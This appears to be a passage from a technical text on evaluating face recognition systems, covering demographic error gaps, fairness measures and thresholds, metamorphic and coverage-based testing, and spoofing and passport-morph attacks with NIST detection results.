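In the results of March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found that the top algorithm had its highest false match rate, roughly one in 50, among West African women over 65. Its lowest, roughly one in 15,000, was among men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50, which makes the first rate 358 times the second. Comparisons between broader groups gave smaller ratios:

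| Groups compared | Average ratio of FMRs, ten leading systems |
|---|---|
| West African over Eastern European | 23 |
| Female over male | 4.6 |
| Over 65 over age 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

Searches show similar gaps. NIST's commentary on its search tests, updated in December 2025, reports one result in which the FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so the East Asian women had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within their own group. That difference leaves a factor of about 60 unexplained. For another algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

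Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

The two errors also have different causes. NIST attributes many of the differences in missed matches to problems with the photography, such as underexposed dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person. False match rates differ between groups even in excellent portraits, and NIST names too few training images of a group as one possible reason. The 2019 results support this explanation, because most algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian faces but a number of those developed in China had low ones. Training data may not be the whole explanation, since the Federation cites experiments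 in which balanced training sets still gave unequal results.

Some companies have narrowed the gaps. The Federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their systems to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced all three ratios in the table over time, SenseTime's increased, and the others had mixed results. Singal described the disparities in NIST's one-to-one results of September 2026 as persistent.

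### Objections to the figures

The Federation lists several reasons for caution. Narrow groups have less data, and dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. Comparing the worst and best of 50 groups also exaggerates the gap. Suppose all 50 had the same true FMR and each estimate was typically off by 20%. The highest estimate would be about 45% too high and the lowest about 45% too low, so the ratio would be 1.45/0.55, or about 2.6. Noise of that size could account for a reported ratio of 2 or 3, but not one of 358.

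Mislabelled photographs also inflate the FMR when one person appears under two names, which may happen more often in some countries' records. If 50 of the 1,000 names in a group each duplicate one other name, only about 50 of the 499,500 "impostor" pairs show the same person, or one in 10,000. Such errors could badly distort the best group's rate of one in 15,000, but they can't produce the worst group's rate of one in 50.

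Photographs from different countries may also differ in their cameras and lighting, which the test can't fully separate from the people's appearance.

Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. That is far lower than the average factor of 23 between regions, which is a more appropriate comparison than the factor of 358 between extreme groups. Klare gave the figure in a private conversation and the Federation reports no data behind it, but it could be accurate for one company's system and customers. Grother and colleagues found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

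### Absolute and relative gaps

If a system's error rate is 2% for men and 4% for women, the absolute gap is two percentage points and the relative gap is a factor of 2. If a new version halves both rates, the absolute gap shrinks to one point but the relative gap stays the same. The Federation thinks the absolute gap matters more in practice, since a system that errs once in a billion comparisons for one group and twice in a billion for another may harm almost nobody in either group.

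Yet a relative gap on good portraits may persist on blurred surveillance pictures, where errors are far more common. A large gallery also turns a small false match rate (FMR) per comparison into a much larger chance of a false match per search. In NIST's example, a gallery has 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with an FMR of one in 100,000 between women, one in ten million between men, and zero between the sexes. A woman who isn't in the gallery has an 18% chance of a false match, and a man who isn't in it has a 0.8% chance, even though men make up four-fifths of the gallery.

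Who is harmed by a gap in false match rates between groups depends on how the system is used. When a pharmacy uses face matching to control access to prescription drugs, impostors are rare, and a false match could allow fraud. When a football stadium checks faces against a watchlist, nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the list, and people in the group with more false matches are wrongly stopped more often.

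### Summarising many groups in one number

Nobody can easily compare two systems by reading 50 false match rates for each, so NIST publishes several summaries. Let e₁, …, e_K be the rates in K groups. Three of the summaries are:

- worst over best: the highest rate divided by the lowest;
- worst over geometric mean: the highest rate divided by the K-th root of the product of all the rates;
- the Gini coefficient: the sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all *i* and *j*, divided by 2K times the sum of the rates.

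The ratios equal 1 when every group has the same rate, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, equals 0. (NIST's web page describes the Gini coefficient without the 2 in the denominator, which would double its value.)

These measures can rank systems differently. The table gives invented false matches per 100,000 comparisons:

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst/best | Worst/geometric mean | Gini |
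|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 3.34 | 0.38 |

For system B, the product of the rates is 1,280 and its fourth root is 5.98, so the second measure is 20/5.98 = 3.34. The sum of the differences is 96, because group 4 differs by 16 from each of three groups and each difference counts twice. Dividing 96 by 2 × 4 × 32 = 256 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.375.

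System B is fairer by the worst-over-best ratio, and system A is fairer by the other two measures. System A works unusually well for one group, while system B works unusually badly for one. Someone worried about wrongful stops would probably prefer system A, even though it scores worse on the worst-over-best ratio.

If group 1 had no false matches with system A, both ratios would also require division by zero, but the Gini coefficient would rise only to 0.25. The tester may have had too few pairs to observe a false match in that group.

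Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, found such conflicts when they tested chatbot-style models that accept pictures. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely two photographs were to show the same person. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had an equal-error rate of 5.13% and the smallest absolute gap in FMR between ethnic groups. But its Gini coefficient was 0.092, worse than the 0.059 of a model with an equal-error rate of 33.69%. A very inaccurate system can look fair because it fails everyone about equally often. In the extreme case, a system that accepts every pair has an FMR of 100% in every group and a Gini coefficient of 0.

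Two other works also find problems with relying on a single fairness measure. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that common measures gave contradictory results for face recognition models, and proposed an index of how much the measures disagree. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found no single measure reliable.

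The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of formula. In 2022 Corsight announced equal false match rates for its Black and white test groups, among both men and women. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, Corsight's worst rate in NIST's results that July was 20.63 times the geometric mean. Both results can be true if NIST's measure covered groups that the announcement left out.

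Equal error rates across broad groups can hide differences within them. Suppose the FMR per million is 10 for Asian men, 30 for Asian women, 30 for African men and 10 for African women. If the four groups are equally large, men and women both average 20, and so do Asians and Africans, but two of the groups have three times the rate of the other two. Testers can divide the groups further, but smaller groups would give noisier estimates, and some divisions need records that testers lack. For example, NIST doesn't have the records to separate Nigeria's Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo populations.

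The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 now covers this kind of reporting. NIST says it mandates both the Gini coefficient and the worst-over-geometric-mean ratio. Öztürk and colleagues say it requires differences and ratios for each group but does not prescribe one overall measure of fairness. A summary becomes a specification only with a limit, such as "the Gini coefficient of the FMR is at most 0.2", and that limit should come with separate limits on the error rates.

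### One threshold or several

Suppose a system's scores for impostor pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2, so the system scores strangers in group 2 as slightly more similar. At a threshold of 4, the FMR is 0.00003 for group 1 and 0.00023 for group 2. This small shift in the mean multiplies the rate by about seven because a strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution.

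Suppose also that genuine pairs in both groups have a mean score of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator has at least three options:

| Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | False matches per million (group 1, group 2) | Missed matches (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 32 and 233 | 0.13% and 0.13% |
| 4 and 4.5 | 32 and 32 | 0.13% and 0.62% |
| 4.5 and 4.5 | 3.4 and 32 | 0.62% and 0.62% |

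Separate thresholds equalise the FMR, but group 2 then has nearly five times as many missed matches as group 1. No pair of thresholds equalises both error rates, because group 2's genuine and impostor score distributions are closer together than group 1's. If group 2's genuine scores were also higher by 0.5, separate thresholds would equalise both rates.

Using a different threshold for each group requires the system to know which group a person belongs to. At a border gate, the passport gives the traveller's sex and age, though an impostor could look for a stolen passport from the group with the lower threshold. A surveillance camera has no such record, so the system would need another network to guess the group from the face, and that network would make its own mistakes.

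NIST advises setting one threshold strict enough for the group with the most false positives, as in the last row. Both groups' false match rates are then no higher than group 1's was originally, but both groups have more missed matches. The ratio between their false match rates also rises from 7 to 9. The stricter threshold may therefore be the better choice if every group's false match rate must stay below a limit, but the original threshold is better if the requirement is on the ratio.

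Many academic studies hide the conflict by choosing a separate threshold for each group and then comparing the remaining errors. Grother and colleagues point out that this conceals the differences in false matches between groups that would appear in a deployed system with one threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) says the practice makes systems look fairer than they are, and notes that the ISO standard recommends a single threshold for all groups.

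### Equal error rates or equally reliable alerts

Even a system with identical error rates in every group can treat groups differently in another respect. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups pass a watchlist camera. The system has an FPIR of 0.1% and an FNIR of 10% for both groups, but more people from group 1 are on the list:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist who pass | 100 | 10 |
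| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 90% | 47% |

An innocent passer-by is equally likely to be stopped in either group. But among people who trigger an alert, most from group 2 are innocent, while most from group 1 are on the list. Officers who treat all alerts alike will be wrong far more often about the people they stop from group 2.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of passers-by who are on the list and *v* the share of alerts that are correct. In each group,

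FPIR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − FNIR)

The formula holds because (1 − v)/v is the number of false alerts per correct alert, and *p* and the error rates determine how many of each there are. If two groups have different values of *p*, they can't have the same FPIR, FNIR and *v*, unless the system makes no false alerts or no correct ones. To make 90% of alerts correct in group 2 as well, with the same FNIR, the operator would have to cut that group's FPIR to 0.01%, a tenth of group 1's.

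Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The first of their three requirements is that a score should mean the same thing in every group, so that a score of 80%, for example, means an 80% chance of being a true case. The second is that true cases should have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who aren't true cases should too. Unless the groups have equal shares of true cases, only a perfect predictor can meet all three. Face similarity scores aren't probabilities, but this limit would apply if a vendor converted them into probabilities.

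The theorems don't set a minimum size for the conflict, and better accuracy can make it negligible. If the watchlist system had an FPIR of one in a million with the same FNIR, more than 99.9% of its alerts would be correct for group 1 and about 99.9% for group 2. However, a threshold strict enough to reach that FPIR on today's surveillance pictures might miss most of the people on the list.

The value of *p* depends on whom the police put on the list and where they place the camera, not on the recognition system. A developer can therefore measure error rates before a sale, but cannot promise that alerts will be equally reliable in all groups without knowing how the buyer will use the system.

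### Similar treatment for similar people

A system can have equal error rates across groups and still treat two similar people very differently. Individual fairness rules this out, and unlike the statistical measures it is something a verifier can prove for every possible input. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, use this definition:

for every x′ and x″: if d(x′, x″) ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ

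Individual fairness has the same form as global robustness, except that *d* measures how similar two people are for the decision at hand. In the simplest version, *d* gives no weight to sex or race, so two loan applicants who differ only in sex are at distance zero.

A simple loan score might be 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.1 × sex, with income and debt scaled from 0 to 1 and sex coded as 0 or 1. The distance *d* between two applicants is the larger of their differences in income and debt. The scores of two applicants within ε = 0.05 of each other can differ by at most 0.025 + 0.015 + 0.1 = 0.14. If the allowed difference δ is 0.1, the score is unfair. Removing the term for sex reduces the largest difference to 0.04.

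That may not be enough, because other information, such as occupation, can reveal someone's sex. Benussi and colleagues therefore also use distances learned from data that account for correlations with sensitive attributes.

For neural networks, finding the largest difference takes more work. As with global robustness, Benussi and colleagues analyse two copies of the network, using straight-line bounds on each neuron. A solver then searches for the pair of similar people whose scores differ most. It can stop early and still give a valid upper bound on the difference. The method gave useful bounds on four standard tables of personal data, including German credit records, for networks with up to thousands of neurons. Benussi and colleagues also trained networks to reduce the difference in scores between similar people. This improved the guarantees by orders of magnitude over an earlier training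 method but took more computation.

For photographs, the distance *d* is much harder to choose. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) treats two faces as similar if an image generator can turn one into the other by changing a chosen attribute, such as skin tone, within a set limit. It uses randomised smoothing to certify that classifiers of facial attributes give both faces the same answer. Its training method increased certified fairness by up to 90% with little effect on accuracy. As with other certificates for generated scenes, the guarantee covers only the changes the generator can make.

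An individual fairness guarantee must suit the recognition task. A smile detector should ignore skin tone, but a face matcher has good reason to use it, since two photographs in the same light that show very different skin tones probably show different people. Individual fairness can also conflict with accuracy in face matching. Suppose photographs *a* and *b* show Ann, and *b′* shows Beth, who looks much like her. If the similarity measure *d* treats the comparisons (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, *b′*) as similar, individual fairness requires nearly equal scores, while accuracy requires only the first to be a match.

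A sensible *d* would have to treat two comparisons as similar when they are equally difficult and have the same correct answer. For example, each might pair photos of one person at ages 20 and 30, with the same two cameras used for both comparisons. But deciding whether they have the same correct answer requires a definition of identity, which is missing. Benussi and colleagues' method can also handle a distance computed by a network, but for faces that would probably mean trusting a second recogniser, which may also have demographic differentials.

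### The same face in another group

In a table of loan applicants, a program can change the entry for sex and leave the other entries alone, so a fairness property can require that the decision stay the same. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) verifies this sort of property by dividing the possible inputs into regions and removing the neurons that stay inactive within each region. The method was tested on 25 neural networks and can return either a proof or a counterexample.

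*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires changing a person's group entry along with any other entries, such as education or income, that would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. Working out those changes requires a causal model of what affects what, and people can disagree about the model.

A photograph has no entry for race or sex that a tester can change, so researchers use image generators to make controlled changes. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, studied programs that guess a person's gender. Ordinary photographs suggested that gender and skin colour both affected accuracy. When the researchers generated faces and varied one attribute at a time, they again found an effect of gender, but the other effects came from hair length, age and facial hair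 rather than skin colour. These attributes often occur together in ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one causes an error.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) applied the approach to face matching in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They generated 10,200 faces, formed 48,000 pairs and collected 555,000 human judgments of whether the two faces in a pair looked like the same person. These judgments served as the correct answers because the faces didn't belong to real people. Three research models were less accurate on the Black and East Asian faces.

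This agrees with the direction of NIST's results. Using a generator also avoids differences between countries' cameras. But the human judgments may be biased too. The Federation notes that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, so participants from one background could give less reliable answers for some groups.

It's also unclear what a generator should hold constant when it changes a face's race. The Federation observes that Black and white people can differ in facial structure as well as skin tone, and that race is a social category without exact biological boundaries. If the generator changes only the skin, many people would say it hasn't changed the person's race. If it also changes the nose, lips and hair, few features are left to make it "the same face". Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues more broadly in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual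 Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* that race isn't a separate trait that one can switch while leaving the rest of the person unchanged.

Narrower changes do have a clear meaning. A renderer can make skin reflect 30% less light while keeping the face shape, lighting and camera fixed. An engineer can then test whether the change causes missed matches, and if the renderer is simple enough, a verifier can check a whole range of skin tones.

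Groups differ most in their rates of false matches, but these are harder to study this way because each false match involves two people. For a fair comparison, the generator would have to change the group Ann and Beth appear to belong to while keeping their faces exactly as different from each other as before, and nobody has a scale for measuring that difference. A generator trained on few West African faces might make both women look alike. The matcher would then falsely match them, and the experimenters would mistake the generator's lack of variety for bias in the matcher.

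## Tests that search for failures, including deliberate deception

Error rates and fairness measures describe how a system performs on existing labelled photographs. Testers can also search for new inputs that make it fail, by editing photographs, running simulations or attacking the system as a fraudster would. These searches can find failures that are rare in or absent from any collection, but testers need a way to recognise a failure.

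### Marking answers without an answer key

Software testers call a source of right answers a test oracle. For a sorting routine, a short program based on the specification can check the output for any list. No such program exists for newly generated pairs of face images, so testers can't check the system's answers.

Metamorphic testing can find errors without knowing the correct answers, by comparing a system's answers with each other. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). If a program returns 0.84 for x = 1 and 0.79 for x = π − 1, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the sine of 1 is. The method also saves the expense of labelling data by hand, as *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out.

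If *f* is the program, a metamorphic relation usually has the form

for every x₁, …, xₙ: if V(x₁, …, xₙ), then R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

V defines when the rule applies, and R is the rule. Every correct program must satisfy the relation; otherwise, a violation wouldn't be evidence of an error. Incorrect programs may satisfy it too. For example, a program that always returned 0 would pass the sine test.

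### Rotating and editing faces

For a face matcher, let r(b) be the photograph *b* rotated by 5 degrees. The relation requires (a, r(b)) to get the same verdict as (a, b). Suppose the threshold is 0.40, the original pair scores 0.52 and the pair with the rotated photograph scores 0.35. Rotating a photograph doesn't change who is in it, so one of the two verdicts is wrong. The system either missed a match on the second pair, if *a* and *b* show the same person, or made a false match on the first, if they show different people. A likely cause is the alignment software, which should have turned the face upright.

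Another relation is that swapping the two images leaves the score unchanged. Cosine similarity always satisfies this, so a failure would point to a programming error, such as cropping stored and live photographs differently.

Unlike a local robustness proof, such a test covers only the images the tester tries, but the change can be much larger.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on four face recognition systems: Tencent, Baidu, Face++ and SeetaFace. They took 200 celebrity photographs and used an image generator to make 13 edits to each, such as adding glasses, changing the hair colour or removing the hair. The relation required each photograph and its edited version to score at least 80 out of 100. Tencent's average was 99.70 and SeetaFace's was 80.29. Tencent's system still broke the relation at least once, scoring 74 when the generator made one person bald.

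Some of these relations are wrong. The edits included making people look younger and turning women's faces into men's. Suppose the second edit makes Ann's photograph look exactly like her brother. A matcher that scores the original and edited photographs at 60 fails the test, although a good matcher should distinguish Ann from her brother. No record gives the correct answer, because nobody sat for the edited picture.

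Zhu and colleagues judged the edited pictures to be valid tests because the four systems gave them high average scores. This is circular, since the same scores then count as evidence that the systems recognise people after an edit. If the generator turned a person's face into a stranger's and a system still gave the picture a high score, both the generator and the system would appear to work.

The researchers also found a correlation of 0.99 between the systems' average scores on the edited pictures and on 2,600 real photographs. This is weak support, because they tested only four systems and each has its own scale, so a system that tends to give high scores will have a high average on both sets.

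Even valid relations can miss serious errors. A matcher that gives every pair a score of 100 passes all 2,600 tests. *Morphy* (2019) describes a further test that this matcher would fail, which checks whether a system that distinguishes two people in the original photographs still does so after the edits. But if a system confuses Ann and Beth before and after every edit, its answers are consistent, so neither kind of test reveals the mistake.

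### Searching for the worst case

Thirteen edits can combine in 8,191 ways, or about 1.6 million test pictures for 200 photographs. Testers therefore need to choose, and they can use the system's earlier answers to do so. Zhu and colleagues suggest repeatedly halving the distance between an input that gets one answer and an input that gets another. If a matcher accepts a face turned by 0 degrees and rejects it at 80, the tester tries 40, then 20 or 60, and so on. Seven tests narrow the limit to an interval of less than one degree. (This finds one boundary. If the system also failed between 10 and 15 degrees, the tester might never notice.)

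With many quantities to vary, the search becomes an optimisation problem. Seshia and colleagues give the standard version for images:

find the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) is one of the wrong answers

A verifier tries to prove that no such change exists below a given size, while a search tries to find one. A search can prove that such a change exists by finding it, but if it finds none, the search algorithm may just have been too weak.

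Simulators allow a search over whole scenes, and they also solve the oracle problem because they record where everything is. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that uses a network to detect obstacles in camera images. Whenever the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle must exceed a limit Δ. After each simulated drive, a search program can calculate how close the car came to breaking this rule and adjust the scene to bring it closer. With a limit of 2 metres, the smallest distance might be 5 metres at noon, 3.1 at dusk and 1.4 at dusk in rain, which is a failure.

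Testers can also use the requirement to decide where to search. If the network briefly overlooks a parked car 200 metres away, the braking system has time to recover, so testers can concentrate on nearby obstacles.

For faces, a simulator can keep one person's features fixed while the search varies the pose and lighting. As with proofs over generated scenes, each failure is only as credible as the simulator. The results also don't give an error rate. The optimiser chooses difficult cases, so 50 failures in a million attempts could be consistent with almost any FNMR for real travellers.

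### Counting neurons

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by the share of its statements that the tests execute. This measure is of little use for neural networks, which perform much the same arithmetic on every input. In 2017 the testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set threshold.

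Tests can reach high coverage without checking much. Suppose the score of the earlier two-neuron network, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1), is lowered slightly to s = 0.45 − h₁ + h₂. A single test at x = 1 activates both neurons, so coverage is 100%, and the score of 0.45 is correctly positive. But at x = 0.5 the score is −0.05, an error the test missed.

Larger networks have the same problem. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported the finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared neuron coverage and several more elaborate coverage criteria with the number of faults that tests found, and concluded that coverage was not a good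 indicator of that number.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposed a replacement called Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together. Kim and colleagues found that this measure can fall when someone adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set still includes the original two tests.

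The Neural Coverage calculation leaves out tests that would lower its value, so the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest. In one analysis, the network's last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

Kim and colleagues still think Neural Coverage could guide programs that generate tests. They also mention a criterion based on which combinations of input features the tests include, rather than on neurons, and say it correlates strongly with fault detection. For faces, a simple version would be a checklist of every combination of pose, age group and lighting condition. With five of each, the checklist would have 125 combinations. It would show which ones nobody has tested, but not whether the system's answers on the others are right.

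### Equal scores, different systems

Systems that score almost equally well on a labelled test set can also behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The models scored almost equally well on ordinary test images, but their scores diverged on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual inputs. One stress test, for a network that detects eye disease, used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

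D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. Training data often contain several clues that work equally well, and chance can determine which one a model relies on. All the clues also work on the usual test, so it can't distinguish the models.

Suppose two versions of a face network each miss 20 of 10,000 genuine pairs in a test, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.2%. On 10,000 genuine pairs in which the person wears a medical mask in one image, the first version misses 100 and the second misses 900. Both versions meet a specification of "FNMR at most 0.2% on the test set", so a developer could replace the first with the second in a routine update without violating it.

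Adding masked faces to the test set excludes the second copy, and each further stress test excludes more models. But someone has to think of each condition and collect labelled photographs of it, so a test set works better as a minimum requirement than as a full specification.

### People who try to be someone else

An FMR covers false matches between strangers who happen to look alike. Neither it nor the statistical guarantees cover impostors who try to resemble their victims. Attackers may want to impersonate someone, for example to use a stolen passport, or to avoid recognition, for example because they are on a watchlist.

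Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, describe an attacker's aims with two lists, one of people an image should match and one of people it should not. A "master face" is an image that matches as many people as possible. With full access to FaceNet, an older network, they produced nine images that together matched more than 57% of the people in a test database. If each image had matched only one stranger in 1,000, the nine together would have matched at most 0.9%.

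Other attacks take place in front of the camera, and biometrics researchers call these presentation attacks. An attacker can hold up a printed photograph, replay a video on a tablet, or wear a silicone mask or heavy make-up. Glasses with a specially designed pattern can also shift a face's embedding while looking ordinary to other people.

In *NIST Symposium*, Grother, Ngan and Watson summarise a 2023 test of 82 programs that try to detect such attacks in ordinary photographs and video. The test covered nine kinds of attack. Many programs could detect prints, replays and flexible silicone masks, and combining several programs improved accuracy. But no program worked well against every kind, and NIST did not disclose which kinds remained hard to detect.

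The standard for testing these detectors, ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023, uses four main error measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) | Share of attacks that the detector takes for genuine |
| BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) | Share of genuine attempts that the detector takes for attacks |
| IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate) | Share of impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts |
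| RIAPAR (relative impostor attack presentation accept rate) | IAPAR plus the share of genuine users whom the system rejects |

Suppose testers present 200 masks and the detector misses 40, so its APCER is 20%. The matcher accepts 30 of those 40, so the IAPAR is 15% (30 of 200). If the system also rejects 2.5% of genuine users, its RIAPAR is 15% + 2.5% = 17.5%. The company ID R&D argues that it is hard to predict from APCER and BPCER alone how a system will work in practice, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. For instance, a detector can miss a poor mask without harm if the matcher rejects it.

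Average miss rates are less informative for attacks than for ordinary errors because attackers choose their method. If a detector misses 1% of attacks of each of eight kinds and 91% of a ninth, its average miss rate across the nine kinds is 11%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use the ninth kind and succeed 91% of the time. An operator therefore needs to know the highest miss rate for any kind of attack, but nobody can measure the rate for attacks that don't exist yet.

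The standard covers only attacks at the camera, not those that feed a false image directly into the software, for example through a virtual camera during a remote identity check. US government tests of such checks are expanding to include deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

### One passport for two people

A morph blends photographs of two people into one face. If one of them submits it with a passport application, both may be able to use the passport. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a morph works best when each person can plausibly claim that it shows only them. In 2018, a German activist obtained a passport with a picture that blended in the face of politician Federica Mogherini. Grother and colleagues cite more than 1,000 reported cases across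 the EU.

People are poor at catching morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Explaining morphs to them beforehand made only a small difference.

Detection software examines the suspect photograph either alone or alongside a live one. The table gives NIST's results over six years. The 2020 figure comes from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020), the 2025 figures from NIST, and the latest from Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

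| Date | Images examined | Morphs detected | Legitimate photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Suspect photograph only | Usually under 12% | 1% |
| August 2025 | Suspect photograph only, familiar morphing software | Up to 100% | 1% |
| August 2025 | Suspect photograph only, unfamiliar software | Can fall well below 40% | Not stated |
| August 2025 | Suspect and live photographs | 72% to 90% in the best cases | Not stated |
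| May 2026 | Suspect and live photographs, one leading program | About 72% | 1% |

Detectors given only the suspect photograph look for traces of particular morphing programs, so new programs can defeat them. If a detector is also given a live photograph, it can compare the two faces, and its results vary less.

If the software flags 1% of legitimate photographs and 10,000 travellers pass a gate each day, one of them carrying a morph, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and catches the morph on about 72% of days. Only about one alert in 140 is a real morph. Mei Ngan of NIST suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases later. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page compares detectors at a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms a day at this gate.

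Ngan showed that the miss rates of leading developers' face matchers had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. Early research by Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna gives more reason to hope that matchers can resist morphs, but Franco adds that the attacks are improving too.

Geometry helps explain why an accurate system can still accept a morph. Suppose Ann and Beth's embeddings are at right angles, so their similarity is zero and the system easily tells them apart. An image with an embedding halfway between them has a similarity of cos 45° = 0.71 with each. To reject it, the system would need a threshold above 0.71, which would also reject many genuine pairs. Real morphs needn't fall exactly halfway, and Ann's live photograph will differ from the one in the morph. But training can't remove the problem by pushing everyone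 further apart, because the average similarity among *N* people's embeddings can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), which is almost zero for a large population.

Morphs also expose a gap in the definition of a correct match. Nazari and colleagues, like most researchers, assume a function that assigns each face image to one identity, but that function has no clear value for a morph of Ann and Beth. If the morph shows both women, it shows the same person as Ann's photograph and as Beth's, although Ann and Beth are different people. If it shows neither, the system should reject Ann when she presents a passport with her name and a photograph made partly from her face.

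Identity labels don't determine how a system should treat a morph. If Ann applied for the passport, the records list the morph as hers. A test based on those records counts a match with Ann as correct and a match with Beth as an error, but a border agency would want the system to stop both women.

The agency could instead require both images to be unaltered photographs of the same person. This clearly excludes an even blend, but it also excludes a portrait from which a photographer has removed a spot. If the rule permits some alteration, someone has to decide whether a picture that is 95% Ann and 5% Beth is still a picture of Ann. Whether a photograph has been altered also depends on its history, which the pixels may not show.

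NIST hopes that solving "the twins problem" will make morphs less of a threat, because a matcher that could distinguish identical twins might also distinguish Ann from a morph of her. Ngan thinks it is more effective to stop people from submitting altered photographs. According to Grother and colleagues, Norway and Sweden already take passport photographs in person, and Germany planned to do so from 2025. Morphs in existing passports will remain usable until those passports expire.

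## Requirements on the whole system, including the people who use it

If an official takes the passport photograph in person, the applicant cannot submit a morph, and the matcher does not need to change. Nobody can say exactly what a vision network should output, so Seshia and colleagues similarly write formal specifications for the larger system, whose correct behavior engineers can often state exactly.

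One such requirement is the emergency brake's rule about obstacles, which Seshia and colleagues write in a logic for behaviour over time:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula can guide a search for failures, but it does not specify how accurate the vision network has to be.

### From a safe distance to permitted errors

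Perception contracts turn such a rule into a specification for the vision part. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a paper on automated landing, defines a contract as a rule M that assigns to each true state of the world a set of outputs the vision part may give. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the vision part's actual output is one that M permits.
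- **Correctness:** if the controller received any permitted output instead of the actual one, the whole system would still meet its requirement.

If both hold, the real system meets its requirement in the states and environments covered.

An example with invented numbers shows how the safety rule determines which errors are permitted. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from 100 metres away at 20 metres per second, and Δ is 2 metres. The camera takes a picture every tenth of a second, and the network estimates the distance. Once an estimate is 35 metres or less, the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared until it stops.

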